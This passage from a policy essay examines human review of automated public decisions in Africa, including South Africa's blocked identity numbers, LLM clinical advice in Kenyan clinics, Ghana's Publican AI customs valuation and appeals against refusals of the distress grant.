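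Better evidence against Green comes from a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which teams could consult an algorithm's risk score, from 1 to 20, for some families and not for others. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children in the group with scores, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because an algorithm-only group was legally and practically impossible.

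The county's teams met the conditions for effective review unusually well. They could read the current allegation, while the score relied on past records. They also discussed each report together and were free to disregard the score. The trial refutes the claim that oversight by public officials cannot work, though Green allows that better design might bring some improvement. The trial is weaker evidence about whether a clerk working alone can effectively review a queue of refusals that software has already issued.

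A further objection is that some reviewers have to answer a different kind of question from those in most of Green's examples. Those examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime, and a person may well be worse at these than a statistical model. Whether Sibya's R1,000 was a wage or a funeral gift is a question about the past, which a letter or a phone call could settle. A reviewer can answer it without being better at addition than the bank's program, so Bainbridge's problem hardly arises. Green would reply that an agency should fix a system that leaves out something essential. That is right where the omission is regular and the data exist, but no bank records the purpose of every deposit, and correcting the formula next year would not help an applicant who needs food now.

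Green argues that human review would let agency heads and suppliers escape responsibility even if the reviewers were reliable. This seems too strong, because a government can hold a minister to account for the formula and an official for ignoring a letter in the file. The danger is greatest where officials must review decisions but have no power to correct them.

### Evidence from African clinics

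The closest African evidence comes from Penda's clinics in and around Nairobi. A clinical officer with a three-year diploma writes up the patient, a language model comments, and the officer decides what to change. When an official reviews an automated refusal, the machine has decided first, but the clinics still show how busy staff treat a machine's advice.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 of them, and clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 (58%). By the study's count, they acted on only 22% of the model's beneficial advice, so they rejected beneficial advice more often than potentially harmful advice.

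Deference to the machine probably explains only part of the pattern. The researchers reviewed the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a mistaken treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could follow such advice, or ignore good advice, by leaving their notes unchanged, and they changed nothing in 62% of all the records. Attachment to a first draft would explain much of the pattern. In a grant office, the first draft is the machine's refusal, so the same reluctance to change it would hurt the applicant.

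Penda later redesigned the program to run automatically and to flag serious problems with a red alert that clinicians must acknowledge. It had to set the threshold carefully, because clinicians may ignore alerts that appear too often. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without this version. Several of them work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model. Clinicians who had the redesigned program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and the effect grew once Penda actively encouraged its use.

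A randomised trial found less encouraging results for patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the program and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the program and 2.0% in the group without it, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Physicians also reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Requiring clinicians to read the warnings did not ensure that they weighed them well. They followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the physicians considered their response unjustified in 716.

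Other African studies are also about medicine. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool for newborn care in two Kenyan public facilities. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to study whether a model could assist community health workers in Rwanda. None of this work concerns administrative decisions, and there appears to be no published African experiment on officials who review grants, insurance charges or identity records.

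An agency could fill part of that gap itself. Laux contrasts a checklist, which records that a reviewer received instructions, with a test of whether the reviewer can use them, and concedes that testing takes longer and costs more. To test reviewers of grant decisions, the agency could thoroughly investigate a few hundred past decisions, mix those files unmarked into the reviewers' ordinary work, and count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they reverse.

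## Notice, reasons and records

People can seek review of a decision only if they know it has been made. The reviewer then has to establish what the software compared, what it found and what an official did with the result. In South Africa and Kenya, administrative law, which governs how public bodies treat people, imposed duties to provide this kind of information before either country had a data protection law.

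### Four kinds of information

Suppose a welfare office stops a woman's grant because her fingerprints match those on another file. Notice means telling her that the office has stopped the grant, from what date, and how to object. Giving reasons means explaining why the office did so in her case, which is that the prints she gave in May match those on a file opened in another town in 2009, and the rules forbid paying one person twice. Disclosing the system's general logic means explaining how the software treats everybody, including how similar prints must be to count as a match and how often the software is wrong. An audit log is the internal record of her case. It lists the files the software compared, the similarity score, the software version, the time, and the official who acted on the result.

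An agency can provide some of notice, reasons and records without providing all three. An information request exposed Kenya's health insurance formula, which may help researchers find a bad rule, but a family still needs to know which of its own answers raised its bill. A complete log doesn't help the woman if nobody tells her about the match. If the office gives reasons but has no log, a reviewer can't easily check those reasons, because the official may be guessing at what the software did and the registers may have changed since.

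In the Mail & Guardian, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky proposes rules for AI agents, programs that can take a series of actions such as updating records or closing files. He says agencies should keep logs that the agents cannot rewrite, and no supplier's contract should stop auditors or courts from reconstructing what an agent did. Simpler software needs the same rules, because a supplier that stores the only log can decide who sees it.

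### What administrative law requires

Section 33 of South Africa's Constitution gives everyone the right to lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair administrative action, and to written reasons when such action harms their rights. Under the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act of 2000 (PAJA), an official must normally give the person adequate notice and a reasonable chance to respond before acting. The official must then state the decision clearly and tell the person about any appeal and the right to request reasons. The person has 90 days to request reasons, and the official has 90 days to answer. If the official does not give adequate reasons, a court reviewing the decision presumes that it was made without good reason unless the official proves otherwise.

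Article 47 of Kenya's Constitution grants similar rights, and the Fair Administrative Action Act of 2015 gives officials three months to provide written reasons, with the same presumption if they don't. The Act also requires officials to supply the information and evidence they will rely on, which for an automated refusal should include the database entry behind it. In Malawi, section 43 of the Constitution requires administrative action to be justifiable in relation to the reasons given, so an agency that cannot explain why its software refused someone would struggle to defend the refusal.

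Unlike most of the data protection provisions, these duties apply whether or not a decision was "solely" automated. But the South African and Kenyan Acts both let officials depart from them where that is reasonable and justifiable, and a ministry would probably cite fraud control.

Joseph and Moloto argue in the Mail & Guardian that a proprietary algorithm violates section 33 if a court cannot audit its internal logic. That seems too broad, because an agency could give a good reason, such as a salary that an employer reported in March, without disclosing its supplier's code. The argument is much stronger when nobody at the agency can state the reason.

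### South Africa's blocked identity numbers

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs keeps the national population register. When it suspects that an identity number is a duplicate, or that its holder is in the country illegally, it places a marker against the number. For suspected illegal immigrants, the software automatically turned the marker into a block. The department's lawyer told the High Court in Pretoria that it could not change the system to separate the two steps. People with blocked numbers could not vote, get a passport or open a bank account, and grant offices turned them away.

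In *P.P.M and Others v Minister of Home Affairs and Others*, Judge Van der Schyff (2024) recorded that the department had recently unblocked more than 1.8 million numbers. Another 702,000 were still blocked when the court heard the case in September 2023. The department conceded that it had followed no fair procedure before November 2022. It had not told people about the investigation or the block, heard their side or given written reasons.

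The first applicant, whom the judgment calls Ms M, is a citizen of Eswatini who became a permanent resident of South Africa in 1998. In 2012 her bank warned her that someone seemed to have obtained her name, photograph and fingerprints and was impersonating her. She reported this to Home Affairs, which found a second identity number under her name. Its officials eventually suspected Ms M herself. In December 2018 they told her that she appeared to have obtained her residence permit and identity document unlawfully, but gave her no reasons despite repeated requests.

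The department had blocked her number by September 2019, but the court could not tell when the department had made that decision. The date mattered because PAJA normally gives people 180 days to ask a court to review a decision. Van der Schyff allowed the case to proceed, partly because the department's "cloak-and-dagger approach" had contributed to the delay.

Lawyers for Human Rights, one of the organisations that joined the case, wanted the court to declare the whole practice unlawful. The department relied on section 19 of the Identification Act, which lets its director-general seize an identity card that shows incorrect particulars. Van der Schyff accepted that blocking a number is a modern way of seizing a card, and saw nothing wrong with a marker that only flags a record for investigation. But the section covers incorrect cards, so the department must first establish that a card is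 incorrect. It needs a court order to block a number while it is still investigating.

In the order of 16 January 2024, the judge declared that blocks imposed without a fair process were invalid, but suspended the declaration for 12 months because the department had argued that lifting all the remaining blocks at once would endanger security. During that time the department had to check each number or obtain a court order to keep it blocked, and otherwise lift the block. It had to unblock children immediately unless it had made a final decision to revoke their parents' status. Before blocking any new number without a court order, it must now explain why it is investigating, hear the person, reach a final decision under the relevant law, and tell the person about written reasons and any appeal.

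The rule on children addressed the harm that blocking a parent's ID can do to their child. In GroundUp's *My parent's ID is blocked*, a 24-year-old says they could not apply for an identity document at 16 because Home Affairs had blocked their father's in 2017.

### Whether "no match" is a reason

Home Affairs eventually gave Ms M something like a reason in October 2020, when it wrote to her lawyer that her fingerprints "matched the ones on record" and that the markers would stay.

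In *Phambili Fisheries*, a 2003 case about fishing rights, South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal adopted an Australian judge's view that the reasons given for a decision should let people understand why it went against them and judge whether it involved a mistake of fact or law worth challenging.

The letter to Ms M fails this test because it does not explain why a match showed that she had committed fraud. The department assumed that only she could physically have supplied the prints. But she had said from the start that a thief was using her identity, and one would expect a match on either account. Other evidence could help decide between them. Ms M produced university transcripts showing that she was a student in Swaziland (now Eswatini) when someone applied for a birth certificate in her name. A witness connected with the disputed application also said that she did not know Ms M. The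 department treated the witness's statement as a reason to keep the block, while Ms M considered it proof of her innocence. The fingerprint software could not weigh all this evidence, so a reviewer would have had to do it.

Van der Schyff did not have to rule on whether the letter was adequate, because the department had conceded that its procedure was unfair. But the order requires "sufficient detail" about why an investigation is under way, and a bare statement that two records match does not seem to meet that requirement.

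"The system returned no match" is usually even less informative. It may mean that the person is not in the register, that a clerk misspelled a name, that worn fingertips gave a poor scan or that the network failed. Each problem takes different evidence to fix. In The Citizen's *Protesters blockade Tshwane Home Affairs over frozen IDs* (2025), Petros Mabuza says that he used his identity document to vote in South Africa's first democratic elections. When he tried to claim insurance after a relative's death, he learned that his number supposedly "does not exist". If the number was blocked, this answer was false and would have led him to look for proof that he had a number, when he needed to find out who had blocked it and why.

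A failed match can be part of an adequate reason. If a rule requires applicants to be in the population register, an agency could write that it searched for a particular number on 3 March, found no entry, and will accept a birth certificate as evidence. This is more useful than the distress grant's message "means income source identified", which does not identify the deposit that caused the refusal. Software could produce such letters in large numbers, because the search already requires specifying the register. Agencies have a better case for withholding the exact match threshold, since it might help fraudsters. Most people who dispute a match need to know which records the agency compared, and can manage without the threshold.

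### Giving notice years later

Home Affairs told the court in 2025 that it had used markers to make people come forward with documents. In practice, the block therefore served as the notice, and people discovered it when they tried to use their identity number. One reader quoted in GroundUp's *What can I do to get Home Affairs to unblock my ID?* found out when they were about to get married. The reader gave officials in Bloemfontein all the papers they asked for, but still did not know why the ID was blocked.

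Van der Schyff (2025) recounts in *Minister of Home Affairs and Another v Lawyers for Human Rights* that the department's later attempts to contact people mostly failed. It diverted R1.12 million from other projects and sent letters, but too many of the addresses were unusable. A notice in the Government Gazette in August 2024 brought in 3,054 emails, or about one for every 225 numbers still blocked. A further campaign brought 2,714 people to the department's offices, but it had lifted only about 124 markers as a result, and 2,184 cases were waiting for documents.

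LegalWise, a legal insurer that was also a party, pointed out that the department's web page on identity documents did not mention blocking. Its link for checking duplicate numbers did not work. But Lawyers for Human Rights could not trace 52 of its own clients, which supported the department's claim that people were hard to find. Van der Schyff extended the suspension until 28 March 2027.

The department also struggled to say what it had done. The 2024 order gave it 90 days to resolve the cases of people on lists that the two organisations would supply, but it missed the deadline. Van der Schyff (2024), in *Lawyers for Human Rights v Minister of Home Affairs and Another*, compared the department's letter about the Lawyers for Human Rights list with its later affidavit. In the letter, the department counted 10 people whose markers it had lifted and 78 who posed a security risk. In the affidavit,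 it counted 13 and 90. The letter accounted for 120 people and the affidavit for 137, but the list had 142 names. The judge ordered the director-general to explain under oath which ID numbers the department had unblocked. The court did not find the department in contempt, but ordered it to unblock the IDs of the organisation's 142 clients within 20 days, according to Lawyers for Human Rights' *Home Affairs ordered to unblock IDs of LHR clients in 20 days* (2024). A log giving the date, official and reason for every change to a marker should have settled these discrepancies.

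By June 2026 the department had unblocked 2,202,368 numbers, according to SAnews' *Home Affairs launches campaign to resolve blocked ID numbers* (2026). It lifted most of those blocks before the trial and may not have investigated each one, so the total is not a count of mistakes. In June it also published a notice, which appears as sponsored text in TimesLIVE's *Home affairs issues a public notice on blocked IDs* (2026). In it, the department admits that it blocked the remaining numbers "without due notice". It gave people until 10 July to appear in person, after which it would cancel their numbers or documents "without further notice". SAnews reported only that cancellation "may" follow. People who missed the notice could therefore lose their identity numbers permanently without a hearing. In August the minister, Leon Schreiber, said that about 300,000 numbers were still blocked, according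 to TimesLIVE's *Home Affairs blocks 300,000 IDs amid fraud crackdown* (2026).

### Police cameras and facial recognition

People with a blocked number eventually find out when a bank or an office turns them away, but they usually notice nothing when a police camera compares their face with a watchlist. A report from the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, examined Chinese-built surveillance systems in 11 countries, including Algeria, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* puts the governments' spending on these systems at more than $2 billion. Thousands of cameras send facial recognition data, vehicle data and locations to police control centres in real time, according to the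 law firm CMS's *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa*.

A suspect would normally learn about a camera match at trial, but CMS reports that few prosecutions have succeeded using surveillance footage. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the report's section on Algeria, said police had arrested many protesters at public gatherings. But researchers "don't know for sure if it was based on the cameras", according to iAfrica's *AI Surveillance Spending Tops $2 Billion Across 11 African Nations*. The protesters probably don't know either.

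Wrong matches can be common even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people a day, 10 of whom are wanted, and the software recognises nine of them. If it wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the others, it produces about 100 false alerts, so more than 90% of its alerts are wrong. Officers may dismiss most of the false alerts on screen without the people matched ever finding out. If the police do stop someone, they may say only that it is a routine check.

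Dube (2026), in *Governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa*, a brief for the think tank Research ICT Africa, identifies seven challenges for oversight:

- judicial oversight
- parliamentary oversight
- data protection oversight
- independent technical auditing
- redress mechanisms
- civil society oversight
- regional oversight

Dube finds that no independent body has clear jurisdiction to hear complaints about surveillance. Courts have a harder task than before because they must assess the software's reliability, accuracy and bias as well as the grounds for targeting someone. Dube also says that governments have spent billions without demonstrable benefits to public safety, which should concern the parliaments that approve their budgets.

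A complaints body would help only people who know they have something to complain about. Regional bodies are similarly limited, because the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights normally expects complainants to try domestic remedies first. Parliaments, data protection authorities and technical auditors can act without a complaint if they have the powers and the access. A judge can also do so when the police need the judge's approval in advance.

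When the state watches a named person, it can tell that person afterwards. In the *amaBhungane* case of 2021, South Africa's Constitutional Court held the country's interception law unconstitutional, partly because it did not require the state to inform people after intercepting their communications. Until Parliament changed the law, the state had to notify those people within 90 days of the interception order expiring, unless a judge allowed a delay. This would not work for a camera that scans everyone in a railway station, because the police would have to identify all those people to notify them, which would invade their privacy further.

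Authorisation before use therefore matters more for these cameras than a right of appeal. A judge or regulator can ask beforehand who is on the watchlist, where and for how long the police will use the cameras, how accurate the software is on the local population, and what the log will record. Only the few people who learn of a match could appeal, and an appeal would come too late for anyone who stayed away from a protest for fear of the cameras. Van der Schyff similarly required a court order to block an identity number during an investigation, comparing a block to an arrest. Lawyers for Human Rights had proposed such orders for people the department could not contact.

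Prior authorisation can still become a formality, because the judge usually hears only from the police. ICNL's *Regulation of digital surveillance and the impact on civil society in Africa* finds significant gaps in South Africa's judicial oversight of surveillance. According to iAfrica, Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University warned that governments could point to regulation to make surveillance look legitimate. These are good reasons to have outside experts test the software and to publish how often judges refuse permission.

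A rule that covers only cameras the police buy would also miss much of the facial recognition in South Africa, which has developed mainly in private hands, according to the Legal Resources Centre's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology in South Africa* (2024). *Comparative view on the use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement*, which discusses the private camera network Vumacam, warns that such systems often expand beyond their original purpose without public awareness. The police should therefore need fresh permission to search a private network or add a new watchlist. When they stop someone because of a match, they can still give notice and reasons on the spot, and the log should let a court check which image and watchlist led to the stop.

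## Overriding a single decision: protection or opening for favours

A log can show that a refusal rests on a typing mistake, but the refusal stands until an authorised person overrides it. An official who can correct a mistake can also change a sound result for money or to help a friend. South Africa and Ghana have both introduced software partly to remove that opportunity.

### Ways to design an override

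Suppose a clerk enters a woman's birth year as 1995 instead of 1965, and the software refuses her an old-age pension. The official at the counter can see her identity card and could fix the entry in a minute. A supervisor would take longer, but sees several officials' changes and may notice if one makes far too many. A committee would be slower still, but probably harder to bribe, because most of its members would have to agree.

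The agency must also decide how much freedom to give whoever holds the power.

| Design | What happens to the pension refusal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | The official changes the result without explaining why | Nobody can later tell a correction from a favour |
| Override with written reasons | The official records the right year and attaches a copy of the card | A dishonest official can invent a plausible reason |
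| Override by two people | The official proposes the change and a colleague confirms it | Colleagues may approve each other's changes unread, or share the bribe |
| Referral only | The official sends the file to another office, which decides | The woman has no pension while she waits |

Changing the birth year is a correction, because it applies the rule to the right facts. Paying the woman a year early because she is ill would be an exception. An auditor can check a correction against the identity card, but can check an exception only if the agency has stated the conditions for making one.

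### The argument for removing discretion

South Africa's home affairs minister, Leon Schreiber, puts the case against overrides most plainly. His department's Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA) system decides tourist visa applications online. In *Release of the Special Investigating Unit’s interim report on Home Affairs*, Schreiber described its decisions as rules-based, overseen by the department and impossible for any official to manipulate. He had earlier said that "you cannot bribe your way through a computer", according to Polity's *South Africa's new electronic visa system to turbocharge tourism, crush identity fraud* (2025).

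The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials who can change results will sell some of the changes.
2. Software that applies fixed rules, with no override, removes the opportunity.
3. The corruption this prevents does more harm than the mistakes that then go uncorrected.
4. Therefore, officials should not be able to override individual results.

There is strong evidence that officials sold visas. The Special Investigating Unit (SIU), a state anti-corruption body, examined visas and permits from 2004 to 2024 and described the immigration system as a marketplace. SAnews' *SIU investigation details level of exploitation of immigration system* (2026) reports that four officials who each earned less than R25,000 a month received R16.3 million in direct deposits. Applicants sent their forms by WhatsApp for quick approval, and money then went to the officials' spouses.

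Schreiber thought the SIU's most important finding was that a handful of officials had allegedly committed most of the wrongdoing. That finding could also support a narrower remedy, since the department might catch those few without taking discretion away from everyone else. According to SAnews, the SIU's own recommendations included vetting staff, writing a step-by-step guide to verification and checking quality before issuing visas. The SIU blamed abuse of the retirement visa partly on the lack of clear guidelines for deciding applications.

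Officials have also used their judgement to stop corruption. In 2023 South Africa's Department of Home Affairs dismissed its Director for Appeals for misconduct that included pressing staff to process visas for undeserving applicants. One was an associate of the Guptas, a business family at the centre of the country's largest corruption scandal. Officials at the missions in Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates refused, so the visas were never issued, according to the South African Government's *Home Affairs dismisses senior official who facilitated undue issuing of permits* (2023). The case supports the premise about bribery and favours, because the pressure came from a senior official responsible for appeals, but it also shows that giving several people a say can protect a system.

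### Whether software removes the opportunity

Ghana computerised the allocation of senior high school places in 2005 to end corruption in admissions. The software was to rank candidates for each school they had chosen by their exam scores. According to GhanaWeb, a regional coordinator promised before the launch that there would be no "protocol" admissions, meaning places given outside the ranking. These admissions later returned as an official quota. MyJoyOnline reported that a deputy head of the Ghana Education Service told Joy FM that 10% of places were reserved for protocol admissions, including places for teachers' children and "legacy" admissions connected with former pupils.

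In 2022 undercover reporters went to the centre in Accra that the education ministry had set up to correct school placement mistakes. *The Fourth Estate uncovers fraud in computerised school placement* (Aziamor-Mensah and Adobea-Owusu, 2023) describes how intermediaries, including a cleaner, took GH₵19,500 to move two pupils. In less than 24 hours, one of the pupils got a place at a school she had not listed as a choice.

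The other pupil got into Mfantsiman Girls', a school in the most sought-after category. According to a ministry memo, only the education minister and the head of the Ghana Education Service had full access to placements in that category. The head of the service reported losing access after about a week. The reporters concluded that one of the two must have approved the change, but a suspect told police that two brothers, one of them an IT expert, had made it. It is unclear whether anyone with a password knew about the change. Police arrested eight people, none of them from the ministry or the education service.

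Ghana's ministry needed some way to correct wrong placements, so it could not simply do without an override, as Schreiber might suggest. But the trade grew up around the centre that was supposed to make those corrections. The quota made matters worse because it let officials place pupils without showing that the software had made a mistake. Radio Univers' *Education Minister vows to fix unfair school placement challenges* (2025) reports that a new education minister promised a review in October 2025 after further complaints about protocol influence.

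Even without an override, people could still falsify the data that goes into the software. The SIU found that officials had let foreign nationals into Home Affairs offices, where they combined a South African citizen's fingerprints with their own photographs to get passports. It also found evidence that people had swapped DNA samples to help applicants for permanent residence. A program that matched the fingerprints or DNA correctly would have approved the wrong person.

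The ETA makes some of this harder. It compares a selfie with the passport photograph and checks the passport against more than 40 parameters (Schreiber, 2026, *Launch of South Africa's Electronic Travel Authorisation*). The department plans to add study, spousal and work visas, which depend on facts that facial matching cannot establish, such as whether a marriage is genuine. Automation usefully reduces the number of officials who can sell a result, but the people who control the evidence, the passwords or the rules may still be able to take bribes.

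### The cost of errors nobody may correct

Schreiber reported that the ETA had processed 216,204 applications by August 2026 and rejected 6,126, or about 2.8%, as fraudulent. In February the minister had said that it had declined more than 30,000 for not meeting the requirements, presumably a broader count. Neither speech gives the number of genuine travellers it refused. If the software wrongly rejected one genuine applicant in 200 as fraudulent, about 1,050 of the 6,126 rejections, or roughly a sixth, would be mistakes. A mistake about a spousal visa could keep a couple apart, which is worse than the lost holiday a wrongly refused tourist may face. The same department kept Ms M's identity number blocked for years over a fingerprint match.

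Ghana's customs service shows what happens when officials may not correct a result. Importers pay duty on the value of their goods, so they can save money by understating it. Anthony Sarpong, the head of the Ghana Revenue Authority, said investigators had found collusion among shipping line staff, customs officers and some importers, according to The Ghana Report. He put the revenue lost to false declarations of origin, classification and value at more than GH₵11 billion over about five years. The authority responded with Publican AI, a Cyprus-based firm's system that compares declared prices with global trade data.

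The system became compulsory on 12 March 2026. The authority's directive barred officers from completing an assessment below the software's value, but if their own figure was higher, it applied. Officers could not hear appeals against the software's decisions and had to leave disputes to a central secretariat. Those who failed to use the system as their main tool risked discipline, according to GhanaWeb's *GRA orders mandatory use of Publican AI system for all import clearances* (2026).

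An override that can only raise a valuation prevents an officer from taking a bribe to set one below the software's figure, but not from threatening a higher valuation and taking money to drop the threat. It also prevents an honest officer from lowering the valuation for an importer who really did pay a low price. Nunoo (2026), in *Freight forwarders, traders oppose Publican AI valuation system at ports*, reported that a coalition of traders gave the example of used engines from scrap markets, which have no standard price because their value depends on wear.

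In April, Sarpong said that Publican flags prices below the range it finds in world trade and that officers always decide the value. Sarpong also accepted that an importer with a flagged price might have got a good deal, according to Agyeman (2026), in *Publican Ai flags risks, doesn't set import values*. These statements are hard to reconcile with the March directive, which barred officers from accepting such a price if it was below the software's value. MyJoyOnline's opinion article *Publican AI and the A–B–C Corridor* (2026) offers a possible explanation: traders understood an early internal memo to make the software's values binding, and later communications softened that impression.

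Trade groups called off industrial action on 16 April after the government promised faster appeals. The groups said it had agreed to restore the earlier appeals process, resolve disputes within 24 hours and expand the appeals committee from six members to twelve, but had refused to suspend the system (MyJoyOnline, 2026). The revenue authority said the limit for resolving disputes was 48 hours, according to Adom Online's *Publican AI* (2026).

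Either limit would be demanding. *Publican AI increases assessed customs collections by $300m* (Nunoo, 2026) reports that Publican had analysed about 366,000 declarations by 17 July and flagged about 24% of them, or roughly 88,000. If importers had disputed one in ten of those, the committee would have received about 400 cases a week. The Importers and Exporters Association of Ghana, which supports the system, complained in August that disputes were slow and led to demurrage, the charge for leaving containers at the port too long. An importer who is losing money every day may pay the software's figure even when it is wrong.

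The government collected more money, though its estimates of the gain have fallen. Sarpong compared the three weeks before and after the launch and found that average weekly revenue had risen 50%, from GH₵2.4 billion to GH₵3.6 billion, according to NewsGhana's *Publican AI Divide Deepens as Trade Groups Clash Over Sector Mandate* (2026). MyJoyOnline (2026) reported that in July the finance minister put the monthly increase at about 17%. The importers' association cited an increase of more than $300 million in assessed collections, which it described as 17.5% above the values importers had declared.

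None of these figures separates duty that importers owed from overcharges, so they cannot show whether the strict limit on officers made valuations more accurate. The association says that identical goods used to be charged different duties depending on the officer, which is a good reason for a common starting figure. But it also reports that assessments of similar consignments still fluctuate.

### Discretion that the law confers

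A government may not be legally free to forbid overrides, even if it is convinced that they do more harm than good. In English law, and in the many African legal systems influenced by it, officials may not fetter discretion that the law gives them. They can adopt a policy and usually follow it, but must remain willing to consider whether a particular case calls for a departure from it.

The leading English case, *British Oxygen* (1970), concerned a ministry that refused investment grants for items costing less than £25. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to keep its rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Kemp v Van Wyk* (2005), holding that an official may follow a policy after deciding that it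 suits the case, but may not treat it as binding.

If a statute gives an official a choice, an internal order to accept whatever the software produces would probably break this rule, because nobody could then listen to the applicant. A default result that officials can depart from would be lawful. The rule does not apply where the law leaves no choice, so an official cannot use it to waive the distress grant's R624 threshold. Parliament can also remove an official's discretion by changing the statute, as long as the new law is constitutional.

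Ghana's customs directive may conflict with the law more directly. The traders point out that the Customs Act makes the transaction value, essentially the price the importer paid, the primary basis for duty and sets an order for using other methods. An officer who has no valid reason to reject the invoice price has to accept it, whatever the software estimates. The Ghana Revenue Authority took much the same view of an older list of benchmark prices, saying officers used it only when they could not accept the transaction value.

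A Ugandan ruling supports the traders. In *Testimony Motors*, the Court of Appeal held that the revenue commissioner had no power to exclude transaction value as the primary method of valuing imports, according to PwC's *Traders’ customs duty outcry*. The ruling does not bind Ghana's courts, and the government could argue that its later statements restored officers' discretion. If officers can in practice accept a documented price below the software's value, most of this legal objection no longer applies.

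The doctrine allows limits on discretion. Article 296 of Ghana's Constitution requires officials to use discretion fairly and calls for published regulations on how they use it. Judge Twala criticised unfettered discretion in South Africa's distress grant case.

### Recording and checking overrides

An agency could let officials override results but require them to give a reason and attach evidence. The software would log every change, and outside auditors would re-examine a random sample. In the pension example, the log would show both birth years, the official's name and a copy of the identity card. An auditor could check the correction in a few minutes, and the woman would get her money without waiting for the audit.

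Sampling works best against officials who sell many overrides. If auditors check 5% of overrides at random, an official who sells 50 has a 92% chance of having at least one in the sample (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), compared with 5% for an official who does a single favour. Sampling would therefore suit a department where a few people make most of the corrupt overrides, especially if auditors also look at how many overrides each official makes.

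However, auditors who see only the file may not recognise a sale, because a forged certificate can look like good evidence. The SIU also had payment records. In one case, an official approved a permit on 20 December and R3,000 reached the official's spouse by the next day. Auditors therefore need a way to pass suspicious patterns to investigators who can obtain bank records.

Someone independent also has to act on the log. Ghana's education minister told The Fourth Estate that technicians could find out which of the two offices had made a placement. The head of the education service had already asked two security agencies to investigate in 2022. One agency passed the matter to the other after a month, and the head of the service said the second agency went no further than an initial interview. Auditors who check a minister's overrides should not depend on that minister for their jobs or their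 access to the records.

Auditors should also sample cases in which officials declined to override, and officials should have to give a short reason whether they override or not. Otherwise honest officials would find it easier and safer to leave a mistake alone.

The right check also depends on what the override changes. If the benefit is a small monthly payment, an official could correct a documented mistake immediately and have a colleague confirm it later. A visa or a place at a top school is worth more to a buyer and is harder to take back, so a second person should confirm the change first. Exceptions also need published criteria. If Ghana published the number of protocol places at each school and the grounds for awarding them, parents could at least see whether officials had kept to the 10% quota.

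## Appeals that repeat the machine's check: South Africa's distress grant

When SASSA refused Brenda Mtshali the distress grant, its counter staff sent her to an online appeal. The appeal tribunal therefore has to do what an official with an override might do elsewhere, and it almost never changes a result. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023) reports that only 0.5% to 0.83% of appeals succeeded between July and October 2022. In each of those months, applicants lodged between 1.2 and 1.5 million appeals against refusals for having too much income, and all of them failed. These are a litigant's figures, since the institute brought the court case against the grant's rules. In August 2026 its counsel, Jason Brickhill, told appeal judges that there were a million appeals a month and that 99% were refused, according to Roberts's *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme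 Court of Appeal* (2026).

### How the rules tightened

The grant began in May 2020 as pandemic relief for unemployed adults, with no means test. Twala's High Court judgment of 23 January 2025 traces its later history. From the start, the minister's directives let SASSA check applicants with banks and against the databases of Home Affairs, the Unemployment Insurance Fund, the student aid scheme and the revenue service. In August 2021 the minister moved appeals online, barred appellants from adding evidence, and set an income threshold of R595 that applied only on appeal. On 22 April 2022 the minister brought the grant under the Social Assistance Act, with new regulations that lowered the threshold to R350, accepted applications only online, and made the bank's answer final if it conflicted with a database.

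Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Neither side disputed in court that the stricter rules caused the drop. SASSA approved about 69% of applications in both months, so approvals halved because half as many people applied. Those who did not apply may have no longer qualified, been unable to get online or given up. These totals do not show how many people the bank check itself turned away.

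The civil society organisation Black Sash sued in June 2022, and the government settled by raising the threshold to R624, the food poverty line at the time. The threshold is still R624, although that line has reached R855, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026). In March 2023 about 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million of them, or 59%.

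The government estimates that 18.3 million people of eligible age have incomes below the threshold. Twala treated all of them as eligible and called it "unconscionable" to budget for only 10.5 million. The estimate does not measure how many people SASSA wrongly refused. Even if all 14 million applicants in March 2023 were eligible, more than four million others below the threshold never applied. Treasury argues the judge was wrong to assume the state should have budgeted for about 18 million people, according to GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*.

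The best-known error figure in the case, a 35% false rejection rate, comes from the applicants, and Twala made no finding on it. The applicants cited a 2021 report by the research unit SALDRU. Officials had told its researchers that the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. Since South Africans often move in and out of work, the researchers inferred that SASSA was refusing about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Nobody had checked this against a sample of refusals. The estimate also predates the monthly bank test of April 2022, so it cannot measure that test's accuracy.

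### Who could have accepted an explanation

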